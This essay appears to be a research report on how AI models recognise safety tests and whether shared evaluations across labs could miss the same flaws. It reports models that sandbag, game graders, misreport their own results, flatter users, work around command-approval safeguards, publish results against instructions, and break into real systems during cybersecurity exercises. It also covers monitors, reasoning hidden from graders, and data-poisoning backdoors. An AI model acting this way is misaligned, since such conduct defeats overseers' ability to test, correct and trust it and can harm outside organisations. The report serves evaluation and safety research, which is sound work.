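| 0% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 13.5% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

More testing can make up for models recognising some of the tests, but it can hardly do so when they recognise nearly all of them. If the models recognise 80% of the tests, each lab still has 200 that can reveal the flaw, and the five labs have 1,000 between them. At 99%, the five labs have only 50 such tests between them and will probably all miss the flaw.

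The table assumes that all tests are equally easy to recognise, but a chance to blackmail an engineer probably looks more suspicious than a request to repair code. Models may therefore recognise nearly all the tests for the most serious flaws and far fewer of the tests for minor ones.

### How well models tell tests from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly scores 1.

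Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall at recognising tests, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. It scored 0.95 on records of agents at work, where two human reviewers scored 0.996. The best models scored lower on ordinary chats, between 0.71 and 0.77. The models' answers cited formatting and artificial web pages as clues, and some named the benchmark. The models also mistook real conversations for tests too often.

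*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 mostly newer models and 746 transcripts. For each model, the researchers chose the combination of up to five questions that best brought out its ability, whereas earlier researchers had asked every model the same questions. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than in 2025, but this does not mean that it got worse, because the two studies used different transcripts and questions.

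Both studies asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can identify a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model with this ability may never have considered whether the task was a test while doing it.

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of what it notices without being asked. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training, on scenarios that resembled some of its training material. Training on tests can therefore teach a model what tests look like as well as how to behave in them.

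Outside evaluators have run into the same problem. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it declined to give a formal assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites this case as an example of a limit on any test of behaviour. METR used a different method, reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment tests.

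### Awareness that grows in ordinary training

Models may learn to suspect that they are in a safety test even if labs don't train them on such tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make its o3 model more capable, before any safety training. During this stage, which included no safety-test tasks, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

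Schoen and Nitishinskaya use a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that are not part of the story a model has been given. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. In one example, a model had instructions not to use code for a calculation, and it considered whether anyone could see that it had used code. The same reasoning could affect its behaviour in real use if it believed nobody was watching.

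During training, metagaming increased on tests of both safety and ability. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because in one scenario the model metagamed more while its reasoning stayed about the same length. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for files with names such as "grader.py" during tests.

If working out what a grader wants helps a model earn a higher score, reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen the habit, even if the model has no secret plan. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that enough training of this kind may produce metagaming in any sufficiently capable model. If they are right, labs that never exchange tests could still produce models with similar test-taking habits, because the labs use similar training methods. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya's detailed evidence comes from one company's models.

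### Recognition that models do not mention

Counting how often models write that they are being tested gives only a minimum for how often they recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that models that answer without first reasoning in text mention tests less than 1% of the time. These models may still notice tests without mentioning them. Even a model that reasons at length can leave out something that influenced its answer.

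Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test without saying so. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers that a model computes while it reads a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the prompts, but not that they use it, since a probe can also pick up superficial differences in wording.

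In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to connect recognition to specific choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from the automated audits. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

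If the judge was right, awareness affected more than a third of the audits for two models and almost half for another. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A choice can also be substantive without being relevant to safety. Researchers therefore can't use the 43% figure to correct the audit scores.

A forum post by Ivanov quotes another Anthropic card, in which a similar tool found very high rates of unstated awareness in a blackmail test. Ivanov takes this as a sign that researchers strongly underestimate how much models notice. But these tools use one AI model to interpret another's internal activity, and the interpreting model can make things up.

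When a model stops mentioning tests, researchers cannot easily tell whether it has improved. In one scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 was under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of its capability training and its release, metagaming in its reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to behave well in tests without writing down why. Some training mistakes can also teach a model to hide its reasoning.

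In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its measurements may be too low. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand more about how people monitor them. Anthropic is particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model with hidden aims could sandbag a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or to avoid closer monitoring.

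### Evidence that models behave better in tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning to measure how awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. They had trained o3 and o4-mini to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or sandbagging. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, The Decoder reports in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the training also led the models to write more explicitly that they were in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added such remarks.

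This is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the remarks instead of just comparing runs with and without them. It suggests that part of the improvement depended on the models' belief that they were being tested. The fall from 13.0% to 0.4% might therefore be smaller in real use, though the experiment can't show how much smaller.

Another method, steering, strengthens or weakens a particular idea in a model by changing the model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic used steering to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests in honeypots, scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct. In some cases the model then became more likely to take harmful actions, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. An evaluator who saw only the results without steering would have thought the model safer than it was.

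Steering could also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to awareness. Researchers therefore tried it on a model whose behaviour in tests they already knew, because they had trained it to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering the model towards real use reduced the habit. This supports the method, although a difference that researchers trained into a model may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself.

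*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the largest recent effect, from a small test of Claude Fable 5.2. The test was a honeypot where a model could cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
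|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. Peralice called the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, used one honeypot and covered only the change that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments.

Other results from peralice suggest how the same tendency could lead a lab that used only honeypots to overestimate a model's improvement. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and almost never on most of the honeypots. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But a closer reading showed that Fable had sometimes misreported the numbers in its own solutions, and it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with accidental flaws in its grading. Peralice's impression was that Fable lied,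 overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

The effect of test awareness on behaviour may vary widely between models, and some studies find that it is small. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models' mentions of being in a test have limited effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites this result and an earlier study of 25 models, which measured whether they complied differently when they thought they were being observed. Only five showed a difference of more than one percentage point.

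### Evidence that models behave worse in tests

The most direct comparison with real use found errors in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They compared six models' success in a safety test with their success at similar decisions in real use. According to Infobae, the test was called "Respecting warnings" and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

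All six models did worse in the test cases than in the real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. If recognising a test simply made models behave well, they should have done better in the test cases.

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to what the models thought the test measured. Overall, the models succeeded in 46.1% of the test attempts, according to Infobae. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection test, the right response to an unexpected instruction is to ignore it, so a model that mistakes a real warning for a planted one may ignore the warning too.

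Those percentages alone don't prove that the guesses caused the failures, because a harder case might produce both a wrong guess and a bad decision. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose or a wrong one shifted success substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between test and real use.

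This result may also help explain the Fable 5.2 experiment. The line that peralice added told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, so Fable could have inferred that the designers wanted to see whether it would cheat. A plain statement that the task was a test might have had less effect, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so only a direct experiment could settle this.

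The comparison is limited because the researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and they studied six models on one kind of decision. People also choose which jobs to give an agent, so the real cases may have been easier. Still, the gap appeared in all six models, and the experiment with stated purposes does not depend on the matching.

A test that makes a model look worse than it is mainly causes false alarms and doesn't hide a flaw from the lab. The test was also still useful for comparing models, because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes, models with better scores tended to do better in real use. But the same process could make another test falsely reassuring. If a model mistakes a test of care with private data for a test of honesty, it might behave better or worse than usual, depending on what the two aims require.

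Anthropic found another way that signs of a test can make a model behave worse. Its researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on benchmarks but refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. It would help plan one if the prompt mentioned grading and the environment contained a clearly visible grader. A lab whose safety tests all looked like ordinary conversations would miss this flaw. Removing every sign of a test is therefore not always safer, particularly since agents often do real work that automatic checks will grade.

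Changing a prompt's style can have a similar effect. Xiong and colleagues (2025) rewrote prompts to look less like tests and found that, on average, models gave fewer deceptive answers. The evidence that Fable 5.2 and o3 behaved better when they suspected a test still stands, but these studies mean that a lab can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use.

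### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can try to remove the clues. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when testing whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding agents inside an AI lab. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, the model's independence and whether it faced replacement. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the resulting transcripts from records of real use.

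This is an unusually strong check, because the institute tested whether its scenarios seemed realistic to the models as well as to people. The report still lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. Models that could not identify the transcripts as a group might still recognise some of them, and a more capable model might notice clues that earlier models missed.

OpenAI expects this problem to recur, because an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Better models are quicker to spot inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that seem to exist only to test them. Replaying real conversations does not remove the problem, because software still has to simulate what the tools would have returned.

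Realistic settings are also expensive to build, which gives labs a reason to share them. If several labs used the same simulated company and the next generation of models learned to recognise it, all of their tests would become less useful at the same time. This might be hard to notice, because the only visible change would be less misconduct in the results. Repeating the institute's check with each new model would give some warning, but only if the model reveals, when asked, that it recognises the setting.

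A lab can instead accept that models may recognise tests, and aim for consistent behaviour. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and allows it to say that it suspects a test. A lab can check for consistency by varying only what a model believes about its situation, as peralice did with one sentence. Recognition matters less if the behaviour stays the same, and if it changes, the lab learns which scores it can't trust.

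### Whether different labs' models make the same error

Models from several companies recognise some of the same tests. Neo Research, a Singapore-based company, gave models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) a well-known Anthropic test in which fictional scenarios threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

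Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for test awareness. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. When Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios classic honeypots for testing alignment.

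These results have two possible explanations, with different consequences for shared testing. The models may have been trained on text about these particular tests, which researchers and journalists have discussed widely. In that case, they could still fail to recognise a new private test. Or they may have a general ability to recognise artificial situations, which would affect private tests as well. Neo Research used a famous test, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The studies by Needham and by Li and their colleagues, which together covered dozens of sources, suggest some general ability.

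Another result suggests that models from different companies use some of the same clues. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge transcripts of real use that the same six models had helped to produce. Every judge, whichever company made it, rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Since all the transcripts came from real use, the differences in ratings were errors, which the researchers traced mainly to the writing style of the models in the transcripts. Judges agreed only slightly more with transcripts from their own model family. If models from different labs respond to the same superficial features, a test with those features may look artificial to all of them.

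The habit is still stronger in some models than in others. For *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biotechnology software company LatchBio examined records of models working through its evaluations. Kimi K3 referred to the test set-up in about 61% of runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, and sometimes reasoned about a grader when there was none. In the earlier calculation, 720 of the 1,000 tests would remain useful to a lab whose model recognised 28% of them, and 390 to a lab whose model recognised 61%. Both labs could still find a flaw that appeared in 1% of unrecognised runs.

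Models that all recognise a test may not all change their behaviour in the same direction. Constantin reports that the Chinese models also adjusted their behaviour when they detected the test. This is the closest evidence to a complete common cause, but it concerns one test, and models can all adjust without all looking safer. The more controlled studies found changes in different directions, even within one company. OpenAI's o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned a test, while the six models in the warnings study did worse in the test than in real use. At Anthropic, a mention of a benchmark made Fable 5.2 cheat less, but a visible grader made Hacker Opus misbehave more.

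No one has therefore shown that errors run in the same direction across labs, though this is most plausible for tests with an obvious purpose. Almost any capable model can infer that a blackmail scenario tests whether it will commit blackmail, and models from every lab have learned that refusing is the approved answer. When a coding task contains an ambiguous warning, models may infer different purposes and err in different directions. The famous honeypots that several labs can easily share may therefore be the tests most likely to falsely reassure them all.

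To find out, researchers could give several labs' models the same scenarios and vary the purpose stated in the prompt, then compare the results with similar cases from each lab's records of real use. Hsu and Arnesen did both parts for one kind of decision. Extending their comparison to other companies would require access to private conversations and work records, which outside evaluators rarely have.

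## Flaws that were found late, and what found them

The record of real flaws checks the argument about shared tests more directly than experiments on benchmarks and judges do. For each flaw we can ask how long it was present, which tests it got past, what revealed it, whether other developers had it and how fast the remedy spread. No documented AI case meets all three conditions of the argument: the same latent flaw in several labs' models, common tests that miss it and a late discovery. Some cases meet part of it, and two from other industries, a bug in internet security software and the exhaust emissions of diesel cars, come closer.

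### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

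OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally looked good in standard tests of behaviour, and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial had gone well. The company later called that the wrong decision.

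The trial shared a weakness with the training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to rate flattery highly, both will favour it. OpenAI had added a reward based on these ratings to the training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The expert testers relied instead on long conversations and their own judgement, and they came closest to detecting the flaw.

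This was a blind spot within one company. Other labs' models had some sycophancy too, as the 2025 exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic showed, but the sudden excess came from OpenAI's combination of changes. It was easy to recognise, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so such a frequent fault could not stay hidden for long. The rollback itself was of no use to other labs, which could only copy the lesson of testing for sycophancy before release, as OpenAI said it would now do.

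### Models that kept trying

The next flaw never reached the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When it ran into a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one case it published results outside the company despite instructions to post them only internally. In another, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together defeated a security check.

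OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Staff saw it because the company had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole task. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity.

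Anthropic had a similar experience earlier with Claude Mythos Preview. It held its first 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use began on 24 February 2026, and the model passed. But Anthropic acknowledged in its risk update on the model that the most worrying behaviour of the early versions came to light in complex internal work, not in the evaluation suite. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on a later model's system card, recounts one episode in which the software that approved the model's commands was out of service, and the model tried roughly 25 ways to get around it over about 70 exchanges.

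Models from two labs had the same kind of flaw, and both labs' tests missed it, perhaps because a short test with a clear end gives a model little time or reason to persist. But nothing suggests that the labs were relying on the same tests, and neither discovery was very late. Anthropic published its findings on Mythos Preview six weeks after wide internal use began. OpenAI doesn't say when internal use of its model began, but it had announced a mathematical result from the model about two months before the July report.

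Anthropic had publicly described its model's behaviour in April, but OpenAI still had to learn about the problem from its own incidents. OpenAI may have started using its model before Anthropic's description appeared, so it did not necessarily overlook a warning. Fix-sharing is also limited because a lab that knows a rival's model is persistent can't infer from that what its own model will do when a task lasts for hours.

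### Graders that could see the reasoning

Labs check their models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, so they try to keep that reasoning away from the graders used in training. If a grader lowers a model's score because its reasoning reveals cheating, the model may learn to leave the cheating out of its reasoning instead of learning not to cheat.

Anthropic reported in its risk update that a technical error let the scoring code see the written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the system card for Opus 4.7 gives that model's share as 7.8%.

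The error therefore lasted through the training of at least four models. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also lists a 4.5 model among those affected, but Anthropic's risk update does not. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the model's reasoning.

It was not the first such lapse. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) lists two others. Near the end of Opus 4.6's training, a separate error let graders see the reasoning in a much smaller number of episodes. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

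Tests of the finished models were unlikely to reveal the error, since a model that has learned to write more presentable reasoning looks no worse in a test, so someone had to inspect the training itself. Redwood Research suggests that a person who read 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have noticed the error, provided they knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For the earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the chance is below 1%.

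In the same post, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later reported that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect the error automatically, run it on past training and found that some graders had seen the reasoning of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this happened in 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether Anthropic's disclosure prompted OpenAI to search.

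The harm is uncertain in both cases. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected its models' ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing their thoughts down. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that its measure of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

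Redwood Research still worried about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they would make up 0.0015% of all episodes, too few to show up in OpenAI's measure. But a very large training run could still contain enough of them to teach the model to leave such statements out. Redwood Research guessed there was about a 3% chance that something like this had happened.

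The same error occurred at Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither lab noticed it until it had affected several models. It could have made other flaws harder to find. But the error was in the training set-up, and no shared test had falsely reassured both labs about it. No one has shown that it made the models behave worse. The public reports concern these two labs, but a lab that has never checked its own training for the error would have nothing to report.

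### Real break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

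That search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of relevant records. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. The behaviour had gone unnoticed for about six months, but Anthropic found the first cases within three days of another lab's report. It needed no new test to find them, because it already had the evidence and had only lacked a reason to look.

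All four incidents took place in exercises built by the company Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. Anthropic had never tested its models in an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted area. Its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

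Identifying the flaw took longer than finding the incidents. On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had mostly written that they thought their targets were simulated. It later withdrew that judgement. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the recorded run and strengthened the evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the setting as a simulation.

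The problem is still only partly fixed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Of the documented AI cases, this one comes closest to the full argument. Models from two labs attacked real systems outside their task, and Anthropic's own checks missed it for months. However, the incidents happened in different exercises, so they don't show a shared test failing at both labs. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown security hole, whereas its own used a connection that was open by mistake. The behaviour also occurred outside Irregular's exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where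 the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### Flaws that someone plants

All of these flaws arose by accident. An attacker could also plant one by slipping harmful examples into a lab's training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to include the trigger.

Checking the data before training might not help either, because poisoned data could have little effect by itself and create a backdoor only in combination with other data. In that case, a lab could test a suspicious dataset alone, see little change in the model, and then create the backdoor by adding the data to a larger mixture.

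If several labs bought or downloaded the same poisoned data, they could all end up with the same backdoor, and similar checks could miss it at every lab. This is only a possibility, since none of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic describe involved planted data.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. Version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012, had a fault in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message, states its length and gets the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. A computer that overstated the length could receive up to 64 kilobytes of other data from the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

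OpenSSL announced the fault and a corrected version in a security advisory on 7 April 2014, after the fault had been in public use for 754 days. Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the security company Codenomicon had found it separately within weeks of each other. Mehta later said he had been reading the code line by line. Codenomicon's *The Heartbleed Bug* (2014) says the company's engineers found it while improving one of their testing tools.

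*How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) explains why common tools had missed the Heartbleed flaw. Many programs that check code automatically could not follow OpenSSL's complicated structure. Other tools feed a program random input and watch for crashes, but Heartbleed involved reading too much memory, which seldom causes a crash, and OpenSSL's own way of managing memory made one even less likely. Anyone else who used these tools in the usual way would probably have missed the flaw too.

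The fault took much longer to find than to repair on most sites. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. Within 48 hours, all of the top 100 sites had fixed the fault. At that point 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, and almost two months later about 3% still were. The announcement also alerted attackers, and the researchers recorded the first attempt to exploit the fault within 22 hours.

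For the largest sites, finding the flaw took two years and fixing it took two days, so faster sharing would have saved little time, as in the earlier calculation with five labs. Heartbleed also supports the idea that different methods matter, since one team found the flaw by reading code and the other with a new kind of test.

The comparison fails in other ways. The affected sites all ran the same code, so they had exactly the same fault and one fix worked for all of them. AI labs train their models separately, so Heartbleed is a closer match for a fault in a tool that labs share, such as an auditing program or a judge model, than for similar flaws in their models. Researchers could also check a website from outside and know within seconds whether its owner had installed the fix, but no comparable check can establish that a model has lost a tendency to deceive. Sites that used other encryption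 software were never vulnerable, whereas all the leading labs use much the same basic method.

### Diesel cars

Regulators used to judge a car's exhaust by a laboratory test. The car ran on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds, while instruments measured its nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, dated 18 September 2015, the software used signs including the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the software reduced their effect, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the permitted level.

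The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015. Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The earliest of the U.S. cars had been passing the official test for about seven years.

Road tests exposed what the laboratory test had missed. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally met it on the road as well.

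Volkswagen blamed the road results on technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then retested the cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015, more than fifteen months after the road results appeared. In Europe, Weiss and colleagues (2011) had already found, in *Analyzing On-Road Emissions of Light-Duty Vehicles with Portable Emission Measurement Systems*, that diesel cars emitted on average two to four times the European limits for nitrogen oxides over whole test routes.

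Other manufacturers' cars had a milder form of the problem. The UK Department for Transport tested 37 popular diesel models for its *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016). In real driving, those built to the newest European standard emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit. The department found no test-recognising software outside the Volkswagen group, but many engines controlled emissions less well outside laboratory test conditions, for example in cold weather. The European Union made a road test compulsory for new car types in September 2017, six years after the results from Weiss and colleagues. The road test at first allowed emissions up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

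With both Volkswagen's software and a model that recognises safety tests, good behaviour under test conditions is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere, and repeating the test doesn't help. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so it was not a flaw that the company would have corrected if it had known. A model can pick up evaluation awareness in ordinary training without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know.

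The other manufacturers offer the better comparison. They built their cars for the same test, and the cars had high emissions in conditions that the test left out. Similarly, labs that all correct the flaws one benchmark detects keep the flaws it can't detect. But AI testers have no equivalent of the portable instrument. Nitrogen oxides are as easy to define on a road as in a laboratory, whereas a tester who reads a million real conversations still has to decide which answers were deceptive.

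### Whether any AI case meets every condition

| Case | Did several developers have it? | Did tests in common miss it? | Time before discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Not to this degree | No, OpenAI's own tests did | About three days | Users and internal signals |
| Persistent models | OpenAI and Anthropic | No evidence of common tests | Six weeks at most at Anthropic, unknown at OpenAI | Internal use |
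| Reasoning visible to graders | OpenAI and Anthropic | No evidence of common tests | At least four models at Anthropic | A scan of past training at OpenAI |
| Break-ins during tests | OpenAI and Anthropic | No, the exercises differed | Up to six months at Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Heartbleed | Every site with the faulty version | Yes | About two years | Code reading and a new testing tool |
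| Diesel emissions | Volkswagen, and others in a milder form | Yes | About seven years in the US | Measurements on the road |

No documented AI case meets every condition. Three of the four occurred at more than one lab, but none involved a test that several labs relied on and that missed the same flaw in all of their models. In the fourth, Golchin and Wetter's experiment with reworded harmful requests, benchmarks did miss the same flaw in several labs' models, but the flaw wasn't discovered late. Labs had known for years that people could get around refusals by rephrasing a request, and nobody has shown that the labs relied on those benchmarks.

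The record contains only flaws that somebody has found, so it could easily be missing a case that met every condition. Suppose the labs' models share ten easy flaws, which take a month to find on average, and ten hard ones, which take five years. If each flaw's chance of discovery stays constant over time, after two years the labs will have found all ten easy flaws but only about three of the hard ones. Someone who studied those thirteen would conclude that most flaws are found within weeks, even though seven hard ones remained in every lab's models.

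Labs can also find such a flaw without anyone realising that it is shared. One lab may fix it without publicising it, or two labs may describe it in different terms. Anthropic at first attributed its own incidents to a problem with the test environment. Outsiders rarely know which tests a lab ran before it missed something, so they usually cannot tell whether a shared test was responsible.

Flaws can carry over from one model to the next, even though labs replace their models every few months. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Anthropic's grading error persisted across models because the faulty code stayed in use.

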